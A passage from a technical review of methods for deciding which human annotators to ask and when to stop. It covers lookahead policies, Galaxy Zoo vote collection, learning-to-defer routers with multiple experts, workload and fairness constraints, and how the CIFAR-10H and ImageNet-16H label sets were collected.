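Most of the evidence on this question comes from active feature acquisition, in which a system acquires measurements, such as medical tests, instead of opinions. The same recursion applies. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Chehreghani, 2026) gives an example that resembles image 3, in which one feature has no connection with the label but shows which other feature does. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) proves that a rule that scores each feature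 by averaging over everything it hasn't yet observed will never acquire such an indicator first.

*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an artificial dataset built around this problem. Each case has a context feature that indicates which block of other features to look at. With three blocks, no noise and equal feature costs, a one-step rule acquires 5.7 features on average to classify a case with certainty, while the best policy acquires 3.25. The gap grows with the number of blocks.

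Looking many steps ahead improves on one-step methods less on real data than on artificial data. Aronsson and Chehereghani score each method by the area under its curve of performance against cost. On four artificial datasets with delayed value, their long-lookahead method scored 0.894 and the best one-step method scored 0.664. On eight real datasets, the scores were 0.705 and 0.682. Schütz and colleagues also found that one-step methods were often among the best on real data, and that methods that learn to look ahead by trial and error could be unstable in training.

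Looking ahead may help even less often with annotators than with medical tests, because each annotator answers the same question, and a reply rarely shows which one to ask next. Large price differences are the main reason to look ahead. If A charged 0.05 on image 3, the one-step rule would no longer stop immediately. A builder with a few cheap annotators and an expensive specialist has more reason to look ahead than one whose annotators all charge about the same.

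### Many weak votes in Galaxy Zoo

Short lookahead has a different weakness when each label is only weak evidence. Suppose only annotators like B are available for image 2. Each "deer" answer multiplies the odds of deer against dog by 3, and the classifier favours dog by about 32 to 1, so it takes four "deer" answers in a row to change the result. A search that looks only three labels ahead would assign these labels no value and so would not request any, however low the fee.

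*Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) addresses this problem in Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort photographs of galaxies and other objects into six classes. The system started from 453 features that software had extracted from each image. After every vote, it predicted the correct answer and the next vote, and calculated whether another vote was worth collecting. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed the system's answer. The average galaxy had 44 votes, far too many for an exact recursion over every possible sequence of votes.

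They replaced the recursion with simulation. The program draws many possible sequences of future votes, each with a correct answer drawn at the end, and uses them in one of two ways:

- The cautious version finds the single number of further votes that works best on average over all the sequences. This underestimates the value of continuing, because a real system can adapt to the replies.
- The optimistic version finds the best stopping point separately for each sequence, as if the system knew the future votes and the correct answer. This overestimates the value of continuing.

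On image 3, with B first and A second, the cautious version estimates the value of continuing at 0.727 and stops. The optimistic version estimates it at about 0.86 and asks B. The true value is 0.777, so asking B is the right choice. If the two versions agree, the model is good enough, and there are enough simulations, the decision is optimal.

Kamar and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 galaxies with 44,350 recorded votes, setting the reward for a correct answer at $1 and varying the price of a vote from 10 cents to a hundredth of a cent. When votes were cheap, the optimistic version did best. It reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, about ten per galaxy, and needed 47% to match the accuracy of using every vote. When votes were expensive, no method did better than hiring no one, partly because the system's predictions were noisier after a few votes than after none, which misled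 every method that relied on them.

The savings are impressive, but the correct answers were derived from the votes themselves. Kamar and colleagues counted a class as correct if at least 80% of a galaxy's voters chose it, and otherwise counted "undecidable" as correct. The experiment therefore mainly shows how many votes it takes to predict the rest of the crowd's votes, though experts agreed with the classes assigned this way in more than 90% of cases.

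*Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (Showalter, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) makes that the explicit aim. The method treats the classifier's output as a number of imaginary votes and learns that number from experience. If the number is four, image 3 starts with 3 votes for dog, 0.8 for deer and 0.2 for cat, and three real votes for deer put deer ahead. The system asks people one at a time until its estimated chance of naming the consensus passes a threshold. On CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, at least one version of this method beat simpler ways of using the same number of votes in nearly every setting. The method treats experts as anonymous and equally expensive, so it decides how many to ask but not whom.

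### Stopping at a confidence threshold

A fixed confidence threshold is the simplest stopping rule, and it can save many labels. With two equally likely classes and independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time. Stopping as soon as one answer leads by two votes gives 94.1% accuracy with an average of 2.9 labels. This is an instance of the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, which stops once the evidence for one hypothesis over another is strong enough.

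Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, extend Wald's test to include a choice between sources. Their method tests which of two error rates a whole collection has. An item can go to an AI, to a person, or to a person after the AI has reported on it. In simulations, this cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. They assume that people are always right, and the result applies to the collection as a whole, not to individual items.

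For single images, a confidence threshold ignores whether another label could help. Suppose the system asks A and then B until its confidence reaches 80%. On image 1 this is the best policy, because the system reaches the threshold if A says "dog" or "deer" but not if A says "cat". With a 90% threshold, the system always asks B as well, although B can change the answer only after "cat", and the net score falls from 0.717 to 0.692. On image 3, even with the 80% threshold, the system asks A first, which scores lower than asking no one. A builder who uses a threshold should at least check before each request that some reply would change the answer or make a further label worthwhile.

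Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, combine a threshold with annotators whose accuracy nobody knows at the start. They have medical screening in mind, where cases arrive continuously and must be labelled on arrival. For each case, their method works as follows:

1. Calculate a trust score for every expert and rank them.
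2. Ask the two highest-ranked experts.
3. Merge the labels by Bayes' rule, treating each trust score as the expert's accuracy and spreading the expert's errors evenly over the other classes.
4. If the most probable class is below the confidence threshold, ask the next expert in the ranking and return to step 3.
5. After settling the case, re-estimate how many past labels each expert got right, using expectation-maximisation on all the labels so far.

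An expert with an estimated s correct answers out of t has a trust score of (s + 1)/(t + 2), so a newcomer starts at 0.5. The method has no classifier or gold labels, so the two compulsory labels give it something to compare. A system with a good classifier would not need them for images like image 2.

Bary and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first had 34,406 pieces of brain-tumour images in five classes, with six neural networks acting as experts. The second had 291 tweets about the weather, each labelled by 13 to 20 of 110 online workers, and the third had 700 music clips in ten genres, labelled by 44 workers. They compared the method with a version that asked the same number of experts about every item. On the tweets, the fixed version needed 12 experts per tweet to reach 88% accuracy, while the adaptive method needed six on average, the largest saving they highlight.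 The adaptive method had less advantage when the average was close to one expert or to the whole pool, because it then had little freedom to vary the number.

No clinician labelled any of this data, so the result supports adaptive questioning in general more than its use in medicine. The method also gives every label the same cost, which obscures the main benefit found on image 3, where a cheap annotator helps to decide when to pay an expensive one.

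### Learning trust from agreement

Updating trust without gold labels means judging annotators by how well they agree with others. A crude version of this can fail completely. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) examined a rule used in production. Each annotator starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 whenever they agree with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 whenever they don't, staying between 0 and 2. He simulated five experts, five mediocre annotators and two who were right at most half the time.

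With three votes per item, the weighted vote was no more accurate than a simple majority. The median final weight was 2.0 for the experts, 2.0 for the mediocre annotators and 1.9 for the worst two. An annotator's weight gradually rises to the limit if they agree with the result more often than not, and their own vote is one of the three that determine that result. With seven votes per item, the worst annotators' median weight fell to 0.4, but the weighted vote was still only about two points more accurate than a majority. Dawid and Skene's method was 3.9 to 7.0 points more accurate than the weighted vote across the tests.

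The expectation-maximisation step in Bary and colleagues' method is closer to Dawid and Skene's and avoids the drift to a limit. But asking experts in order of trust creates other problems. An expert who is right 80% of the time has about a 10% chance of getting at most one of their first three labels right. Their trust score would then be 0.4 or lower, even if it were calculated from the correct answers. If the system always asks the most trusted experts first, this expert may get few chances to raise their score.

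Those chances would also come mostly on hard cases, because the system asks lower-ranked annotators only when higher-ranked ones fail to settle an image. If A is right on 98% of clear pictures and 62% of dim ones, but the system asks A only about dim pictures, it would estimate A's accuracy at about 62% and keep A low in the ranking.

Bary and colleagues compare ranking experts by trust score alone, by trust score plus a bonus for experts whose accuracy is still uncertain, and at random. Ranking by trust alone worked best on the tumour images, where asking several experts per case already provided some exploration. But it also distributed the work very unevenly. On a scale from 0 (equal workloads) to 1 (extreme inequality), it scored 0.61 on those images at a threshold of 80%, compared with 0.13 for the ranking with a bonus. Giving every annotator a small random share of images, including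 some with gold labels, would correct both the unlucky starts and the bias towards hard cases.

The risk grows if the classifier's answer also counts as a vote when the system judges annotators. Beskorovainyi warns that the classifier could then reinforce its own errors, because the system would give more weight to annotators who share its mistakes and less to those who correct them. He suggests limiting the classifier's weight and sending a fixed share of items only to people, but he tested neither idea.

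### When agreement stops being evidence

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous for a system that stops when people agree, because it may never reach the annotator who would have disagreed. Suppose that several annotators have A's confusion matrix, but that one deer in ten looks so much like a dog that they all answer as they would for a real dog. On other deer they say "dog" only 2% of the time, so the matrix entry is still 0.10. If the first few annotators all call image 1 a dog, the odds of dog against deer develop as follows:

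| Answers of "dog" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds assuming independence | 1.25 | 10 | 80 | 640 |
| Correct odds | 1.25 | 10 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

The first label is as informative as the matrix implies, but the later ones add almost nothing. A system that assumes the labels are independent passes a 95% threshold after two of them, while the correct probability of dog stays below 95% however many of these annotators agree.

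Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that the independence rule can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label in this way. Their method tracks both explanations for agreement, that the label is right and that the annotators share a bias. It plans several steps ahead, choosing whether to accept the label, have someone check it, send it to an arbitrator, get a fresh label or leave the item unresolved. If people who see a proposed answer tend to approve it for the same wrong reason, a fresh label can help where another check can't.

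In simulations with known parameters, planning ahead reduced the expected loss by an average of 10% compared with looking one step ahead. On a set of factual claims checked by language models, planning ahead also lowered quality-control costs by 17% and produced no labelling errors. The method handles only two classes, and a builder would need gold labels to estimate how often each bias occurs. Without the full method, a builder can still require that the last label before stopping come from someone with different training or a better view of the image.

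### The price of waiting

Asking in sequence takes longer, because each annotator has to answer before the system can choose the next. The recursion can account for this delay by subtracting a charge for every round. On image 1, asking B after A answers "cat" gains 0.099 net of B's fee, so it is worthwhile if another round costs less than that. For image 3, the charge must be much smaller. The policy gains 0.027 over the classifier and takes 1.5 rounds on average, so it is worse than the classifier alone once a round costs more than 0.018, or 36 cents if a mistake costs $20.

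Asking annotators one at a time adds little to the total time needed to label thousands of images, since annotators can work on other images in the meantime. The delay matters more when each answer is urgent, as when a harmful post stays online until someone has judged it.

Asking in small batches takes more labels than asking one person at a time, but fewer rounds. In the two-class example with annotators who are right 80% of the time, the system could ask three people at once, then two more only if the first three disagree. The result always matches a majority vote of five, so it is right 94.2% of the time. This takes 4.0 labels and 1.5 rounds on average, compared with 2.9 labels and 2.9 rounds for asking one at a time until one answer leads by two. If each label costs 0.03, batching is better overall when the delay from each round is valued at more than about 0.02 in the same units.

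Annotators may also be unavailable. When an expert is unavailable, Bary and colleagues pass the case to the next one at no charge, which assumes that the system can quickly detect that someone won't answer. Kamar and colleagues account for the chance that no more votes will arrive. Availability matters for plans like the one for image 3, where B's label is worth buying only if A is likely to be available when B says "deer". If A were available only half the time, the plan would gain 0.0285 on average after A's fees, which is less than B's fee of 0.03, so the system should not start it.

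## Learning whom to ask from past decisions

The methods so far describe each annotator by a confusion matrix or a single accuracy figure and then calculate whom to ask. A system can also learn this choice directly by training a router, a model that takes an image and picks either the classifier or one of the annotators to label it. The training data are past images with their true labels and the annotators' answers. This is learning to defer, extended to several annotators.

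A router can use differences in an annotator's accuracy that a confusion matrix averages away. Suppose B has spent years on night-camera footage and is right on 85% of blurred pictures, but rushes through clear ones and is right on only 35% of them. If half the pictures of each animal are blurred, B's matrix still has 0.60 on the diagonal. Now let image 1 be blurred and the other two images clear. A system that relies on the matrices sends image 1 to A, for a net score of 0.70. A router that has learned that B is better on blurred pictures sends it to B, for a net score of 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82. This raises the total for the three images from 2.40 to 2.52.

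A builder who suspected that blur mattered could get the same result by using a separate matrix for blurred pictures. A router can learn the effect of blur without anyone suspecting it in advance, but it needs enough past answers to do so.

### The cost and its surrogate

As before, the cost c_j of choosing option j is its fee β_j, plus 1 if its answer is wrong. The classifier's fee is zero. The aim is to find a router that minimizes the average cost.

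Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that training can't minimise this cost directly. Neural networks learn by making small adjustments in whichever direction lowers the cost. But this cost depends only on which option has the highest score, so it stays the same until the choice flips, and then it jumps. Small adjustments therefore usually don't change it, and there is no slope to show which direction would lower it.

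Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* gives a standard one. The router turns its scores into shares s_j that sum to 1, and the loss for one training image is

Σ_j (C − c_j) × (−log s_j),

where C is a number at least as large as any possible cost. Cheap options get large weights, so the loss falls when the router gives them larger shares. In the running example C can be 1.10, the cost of a wrong answer from A. Over many blurred images like image 1, the loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the average weights:

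| | Expected cost | Average weight | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

B has the lowest expected cost and ends up with the largest share, so the router picks B.

A surrogate with this property is called consistent. As training brings the surrogate loss down to its minimum, the real cost approaches its minimum too. This guarantee can be weak in practice. For this surrogate, the excess cost is at most 2√(C × excess surrogate loss), so a router within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate loss could still cost 0.21 more per image than the best router. Basic consistency also assumes that the router can represent any function. Mao and colleagues therefore design surrogates with an additional guarantee that minimising the surrogate finds a zero-cost router if one exists among the kind being trained. This rarely applies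 when there are fees, because every paid label costs something.

Reasonable-looking surrogates can also be inconsistent. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* considers experts who can answer with or without an extra piece of purchased information. Suppose one expert costs 0.10 without it and 0.90 with it, and another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But a surrogate that multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information gives the first expert a score of 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and the second 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40. It therefore picks the second expert, whose score is lower, because the 0.90 option raises the first expert's score even though nobody would use it.

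### One-stage and two-stage training

In two-stage training, the builder trains the classifier, freezes it, and then trains a router that treats the classifier as one more expert. In one-stage training, the builder trains the classifier and router together, so the classifier can specialise in the images it will label, at the expense of accuracy on those that people will handle. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of such complementary classifiers.

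That specialisation is also a risk. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue against joint training in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* because the classifier will be worst on the images that the system expects to send to people. If half the annotators are on holiday, the classifier has to label those images itself. Two-stage training also suits a builder who already has a good classifier and can't retrain it.

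One-stage training has a further problem when there are many annotators. The usual method puts the classes and the annotators in one list, so with ten classes and five annotators the model chooses among 15 options. For each training image, it rewards the true class and every annotator who was right. If 20 annotators label an image correctly, the training signal is 21 times as strong as from the true class alone, so the images that everybody finds easy dominate the training. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao et al., 2026) shows that this setting inherently makes the classifier underfit, meaning that it learns its own task poorly. With a single annotator, this happens only under specific conditions.

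Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one correct expert per image. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that it rewards whichever correct expert already has the highest score and lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so an early lead can become permanent. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on inputs that several experts got right, while Montreuil and colleagues' method did so with probability 0.994. A related difficulty, described in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), is that a few experts are often the best choice for most inputs. A common response is to give specialists extra weight in training, but this makes the training data differ from the inputs the system will meet in use.

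Montreuil and colleagues' method takes the annotators out of the shared list. One part of the model estimates the class probabilities, which sum to 1. A separate output for each annotator estimates the chance that this annotator is right, and these chances don't have to sum to 1. The router compares the highest class probability with the highest annotator chance. Adding a second annotator who resembles the first no longer changes how strongly the classifier learns.

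They tested this on CIFAR-10, the photographs that CIFAR-10H relabels, with simulated experts whose abilities largely overlapped. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers:

| | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Separate outputs | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Shared list, every correct expert rewarded | 81.5 | 79.0 | 71.2 |

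The shared list did worse than using no experts, and got worse as the pool of experts grew. The separate outputs did about one point better than the classifier and kept that gain as the pool grew.

With real labels from CIFAR-10H, the differences were much smaller. The researchers attached routers to a frozen network that was right on 89% of images and gave the routers 5, 10 or 20 human answers per image. The separate outputs reached 96.2% accuracy with every pool size, and most of the other methods reached between 95.3% and 96.0%. But each "expert" was a position in the list of answers, which different workers filled on different images. The routers therefore had no individual habits to learn, so the experiment tests when to ask a person but not whom to ask.

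A third test used data on forest cover, with five trained models as experts. The system was right on 93.4% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the classifier inside the system was right on 94.1%, so the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred. It is worth comparing any router with its own classifier in this way before putting it into use.

Montreuil and colleagues also tested unequal fees. The first expert in the list charged β, the second β/2, the third β/3 and so on, and β rose in steps from 0 to 0.8. Their method had the lowest average total of errors and fees at every level. As β rose, the share of inputs the classifier kept grew from 77% to 94%, while its own accuracy stayed at about 92%. The test shows that the router responds sensibly to fees, but because the fees were set arbitrarily by list position, it doesn't show how well the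 router would work if better annotators charged more.

The separate outputs estimate each annotator's chance of being right, so a builder can use these estimates directly in the deferral rule from the section on fees. The builder doesn't have to retrain the router when a fee changes.

In the same study, when the classifier and router were separate networks, average accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between one-stage and two-stage training. Letting them share most of a network and training them together was slightly better, at about 95.9% compared with 95.5%. For most builders, that gain is too small to outweigh the risk that Alves and colleagues describe.

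### Paying for training answers

Standard training methods need every annotator's answer on every training image. For 1,000 images, answers from A and B cost 130. In the example, sending a blurred picture like image 1 to B instead of A gains 0.12, so the router would have to redirect nearly 1,100 such pictures to recover that cost.

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this cost by buying only the most informative answers. They assume that the true labels are already known and start with a large set of candidate routers. For each training image, the method takes these steps:

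1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Measure how much the remaining candidate routers disagree about using this expert on this image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Buy the expert's answer with that probability.
3. Give the answer a weight of 1 divided by the probability of having bought it.
4. Drop the candidates whose weighted record is clearly worse than the best one's.

The weights keep the estimates unbiased. With two experts and a disagreement of 0.25, the system asks a given expert with probability 0.5 × 0.25, or one in eight. Each answer it gets this way counts eight times, to represent the similar answers it didn't request.

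DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets against a standard method that asks every expert about every example. The two methods were about equally accurate, but theirs requested roughly 35% to 40% as many answers on two-class datasets and less than 30% as many on datasets with more classes.

Most of this saving comes from never asking more than one expert about the same example. There was one expert per class, so this rule alone limits purchases to 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. Choosing which examples to ask about saved a further 20% to 30% of the purchases on the two-class datasets. A builder who can't implement the full method could get much of the benefit by asking one randomly chosen annotator about each training image. In the running example, this cuts the expected cost from 130 to 65.

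The simulated experts also made the task unusual, because each was always right about one class and guessed on the others. Picking the best expert for an example therefore amounted to recognising its class. A router that could do this perfectly could classify the examples without the experts. Human annotators' skills overlap much more, and the differences between them are harder to learn.

Alves and colleagues use a different method that also needs only one answer per training case. They train a single model to predict, from the case and an analyst's identity, whether that analyst would be right. What the model learns from one analyst's answers also improves its predictions for the others, which helps when each has labelled only a few cases. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes how Nguyen and colleagues instead fill in the missing answers by expectation-maximisation.

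### Learning how many people to add

A router that defers throws away the classifier's probabilities, which earlier sections showed to be valuable. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, train a system called LECOMH to combine instead. One network looks at the image and decides how many people to add to the classifier: none, one, two or three. The system draws that many at random from the pool, and a second network turns their labels and the classifier's probabilities into a final answer. Training minimises

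prediction loss + λ × expected number of people,

so λ plays the part of a fee that is the same for everyone. The training images need no gold labels, because an existing method first merges their noisy labels into a consensus.

On CIFAR-10H, LECOMH classified 98.77% of images correctly when the classifier handled half of them alone. The classifier by itself got 97.39% right, and a majority vote of three people got 97.48%. LECOMH therefore got 1.38 more images right per 100 than the classifier did. Each image in the other half needed one to three human labels, or 50 to 150 labels per 100 images overall. Those labels are worth buying only if a mistake costs more than about 36 to 109 times the fee for one label, depending on how many people the system added.

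LECOMH picks annotators at random, so it can't use differences between them. Its successor, LECODU, can also defer to annotators, but still picks them at random. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents the next version, CL2DC, which selects a particular person. With three annotators, it has seven options: using the classifier alone, deferring to any one of the three, or combining the classifier with any one of them.

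CL2DC also replaces λ with a target for coverage, the share of images that the classifier handles alone. The researchers found λ hard to use because a small change often pushed coverage to 0% or 100%. Their training loss adds a penalty that grows whenever average coverage falls below the target. CL2DC asks at most one person about each image, so a coverage target also fixes the number of labels, but not the total fees if people charge different amounts.

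On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes, accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 88.9 for CL2DC and 81.2 for LECODU. The annotators were simulated specialists, each reliable on about a third of the subject areas and wrong half the time on the rest. With real annotators of colon slides, chest X-rays and images of mouse bone, CL2DC's advantage shrank to between 1.9 and 3.3 points. The two methods differ in more than how they choose people, so that choice doesn't account for all of the advantage. But the pattern suggests that choosing the right person matters most when people have clearly separate specialities, and simulations tend to exaggerate that separation.

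### Correcting an answer before using it

*A Query Is Not a Commitment*, mentioned earlier for correcting biased forecasts, is from the same group as the work on separate outputs. Suppose a sensor always reads 2 degrees too high, each reading carries a fee of 0.5, and the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 3. Using the reading unchanged gives a total loss of 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, which is worse than the forecast, but removing the bias first reduces the loss to 0.5, which is better.

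The system has to buy readings to learn the correction. Early on, when it has removed only a quarter of the bias, the total loss from a reading is still 2.25 + 0.5 = 2.75, so a reading barely seems worth buying. If the fee were slightly higher, the system would stop buying and never learn the rest of the correction. The method therefore adds a bonus to sources whose corrected error is still uncertain, and the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. It chooses the form of the correction before it sees the answer, based on how far earlier answers from the same source differed from its own forecast and how wrong they were. For a new source, it starts from a correction shared by all sources.

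On weather data from Jena in Germany, the researchers tested six fee levels. At the lowest fee, the method bought answers in 96% of cases, and its total of errors and fees was 3.71, compared with 4.02 for the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. At 50 times that fee, it bought answers in 0.1% of cases, and the two totals were almost equal (4.17 and 4.18). In another test, the researchers added the same correction method to two simpler routers. The full method matched the better of the two on three of the four data streams and beat both on the fourth, so most of the benefit seems to come from the correction rather than from more sophisticated routing.

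The experts in these tests were models or simulated sensors, and the true value became known after every forecast, whether or not the system had consulted an expert. Image labelling has no such feedback unless someone establishes the gold label. For labels, the confusion matrix already corrects for an annotator's systematic errors, such as swapping cats and dogs.

### How much a router must know about people

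Whatever the method, the router depends on an estimate of each person's chance of being right. The theorem by Nalisnick and colleagues mentioned earlier covers the case where this estimate equals the person's actual accuracy within each of certain groups of images. In that case, the router makes the best possible decisions if and only if no group mixes images that should go to the person with images that shouldn't.

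Suppose a classifier is right half the time on a set of images, half of which are blurred. If the router treats all the images as one group, it estimates annotator B's accuracy at 60% and sends B everything, so overall accuracy is 60%. If it separates blurred images from clear ones, it sends B only the blurred ones, and overall accuracy rises to 67.5%. Dividing the blurred images further, into foggy ones on which B is 80% accurate and dark ones on which B is 90% accurate, doesn't change which images go to B, because B is more accurate than the classifier on both.

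The more specialized a person's expertise, the more often the person and the classifier trade places as the more accurate one from one kind of image to the next, so the router needs finer groups of images. In the extreme, the router would need nearly all of the person's knowledge and could make the predictions itself. Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the router the classifier's probabilities as an input. Most existing routers estimate the person's accuracy from the image alone, so their groups must also reflect differences in the classifier's confidence.

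Finer groups don't help when people use information that isn't available to the system. Suppose an annotator recognises the place where half of the pictures were taken and knows which animals live there. She is right 95% of the time on those pictures and 45% on the rest. The router can't separate the two halves, so it estimates her accuracy at 70% on every picture. If the classifier is right 75% of the time on both halves, the router never sends her a picture. With the missing information, it would send her the pictures she recognises and reach 85%. No amount of training data recovers those 10 points. The loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the annotator or the classifier is more accurate. If the classifier were right only 40% of the time on both halves, for example, the router should send her every picture.

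Merging can use hidden information once a label has been bought, but the decision to buy the label is made without it. If the annotator can tell at a glance whether she recognises the place, the practical remedy is to ask her that first. Her answer is worth up to 0.10 per image before her labelling fee, and it takes far less of her time than a full label.

### Limits on workload

A router that assigns each image separately may send the best annotator more work than that person can do. Alves and colleagues note that if one expert always beats the classifier and everyone else, the ideal router without workload limits sends that expert every case.

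A penalty for consulting each expert discourages overuse but doesn't guarantee that workloads stay within limits, and penalties fixed during training can't adjust to shifts and days off. DeCCaF leaves the limits out of training. It estimates each analyst's chance of being right on every case in a batch, and then a standard optimisation program finds the best assignment for the analysts available that day.

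Assigning cases as a batch can give better results than assigning them one at a time. Suppose annotators A and B can each label one more image. On the first image, A would be right 90% of the time and B 85%. On the second, A would be right 80% of the time and B 50%. A system that assigns the images one at a time gives the first to A, which leaves the second to B, for 1.40 expected correct answers. Giving the first to B and the second to A raises that to 1.65.

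In tests on fraud alerts with different teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the total weight of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods, with missed fraud and false alarms weighted differently. Alves and colleagues simulated the analysts because no sizeable public dataset has several people's decisions on the same cases. They made each analyst's errors depend on the details of the case, which is more realistic than the usual practice of simulating experts who are always right on some classes and guess at random on others. The simulation doesn't include the way real analysts tire and learn.

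### Fair allocation

Low average error can hide high error for a minority. Suppose one moderator, D, is right on 95% of ordinary posts but only 70% of posts in a certain dialect, while another, E, is right on 88% of both. If one post in ten is in the dialect, D's average accuracy is 92.5%. A system that relies on averages sends every post to D, who misjudges 30% of the dialect posts. A router that sends the dialect posts to E and the rest to D lowers the error rate on dialect posts to 12% and raises overall accuracy to 94.3%.

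In this example the fairer routing is also the more accurate one, but a router may not learn it. If the people who supplied the gold labels misread the dialect as D does, D will appear to be the more accurate moderator in the training data, and the router will learn to prefer D. A builder should therefore report error rates separately for each group and get the gold labels for dialect posts from people who know the dialect.

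*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) models each member of a team individually because people differ in their biases as well as their skills. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) criticises the method for requiring every team member's decision on every training case. If everyone in a team of ten reviews every case, the team gets through only a tenth as many cases as it would with one reviewer per case. Keswani and colleagues suggest estimating the missing decisions, but this can go wrong when past assignments weren't random. If a firm has always given its hardest cases to senior staff, for example, their record will look worse than it should.

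### When confusion matrices are the better choice

With few labels, a router can easily learn patterns that aren't there. Suppose B has labelled 40 gold images and has a true accuracy of 60% on all of them. If the router considers 50 unrelated features that each split the images into two halves of 20, there is a roughly even chance that at least one feature will show an accuracy gap of 40 points or more by luck. That is almost as large as the real gap between blurred and clear pictures in the earlier example. Using a matrix with a sensible prior avoids such false gaps, though it also misses real ones. A builder with a few dozen gold images per annotator should use matrices and split them only by features that are likely to matter.

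Matrices are also easier to maintain when the pool changes. When somebody joins, the builder only has to estimate one new matrix, whereas an ordinary router needs more training because it has no output for the newcomer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes two newer methods, L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, that reduce this disadvantage by inferring how to use an unfamiliar expert from a small set of that person's answers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the pool and people's reliability change during use, and learns only from the option it chose each time. But this requires checking whether each chosen answer was right, which an annotation project usually can't do without paying for a gold label.

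Matrices are also more flexible when several people may label the same image, because Bayes' rule gives an updated probability after every answer. A router trained to pick one person doesn't produce this probability, and one trained to pick groups has to choose among all possible groups.

A builder can start with matrices and later train a router on the answers that accumulate. Those answers will be a biased sample, because a system that never requests labels for images like image 2 collects no data on how well people label them. Giving every annotator a small random share of images, as suggested earlier, also fills this gap. The builder can use the answers from that share to check whether any annotator's accuracy varies enough between images to make a router worth training.

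## Measuring accuracy and cost on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H

Most of the image experiments in the earlier sections use CIFAR-10H or ImageNet-16H, two public collections of human labels. The way researchers gathered those labels limits what these experiments can show.

### How researchers collected the labels

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers hired 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each worker labelled 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels. Workers also saw an obvious image after every 20 as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these right.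 The other 2,557 workers supplied 511,400 labels, about 51 per image. Each worker earned $1.50 for about 15 minutes' work, or 0.75 cents per label.

The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are small. People make so few mistakes on sharp photographs of clearly different things that a modest number of answers would reveal little.

ImageNet-16H comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They took 1,200 photographs from ImageNet, 75 for each of 16 classes, and distorted each one at four noise levels, which gave 4,800 pictures. Their 145 participants labelled 200 pictures each and produced 28,997 labels, at least six per picture.

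These participants, unlike the CIFAR-10H workers, also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The ratings helped, despite the doubts about self-reported confidence mentioned at the start. When Steyvers and colleagues combined one person's answer with one network's probabilities, including the ratings raised accuracy from 92.8% to 93.3% at the lowest noise level and from 73.8% to 74.8% at the highest.

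### No fixed team labelled every image

Each CIFAR-10H worker saw only 2% of the images. If the assignment was random within each class, two workers have about four images in common, and there is almost certainly no image that all five members of a team labeled. The dataset therefore can't be used to look up how five particular people would have labeled a whole test set.

One solution is to draw real labels at random. Kerrigan and colleagues drew one worker's label for each image, and Nalisnick and colleagues sampled from the answers that each ImageNet-16H image received. Harder images therefore still get more wrong labels. But the "annotator" is a different person on each image, so the confusion matrix describes the crowd. Experiments like this can show when to request a label, but not which annotator to ask.

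An experiment that needs several labels per image should draw them without replacement. Five draws with replacement from six labels repeat at least one label 91% of the time. These repeats make the merged probability too extreme because the same label is counted more than once.

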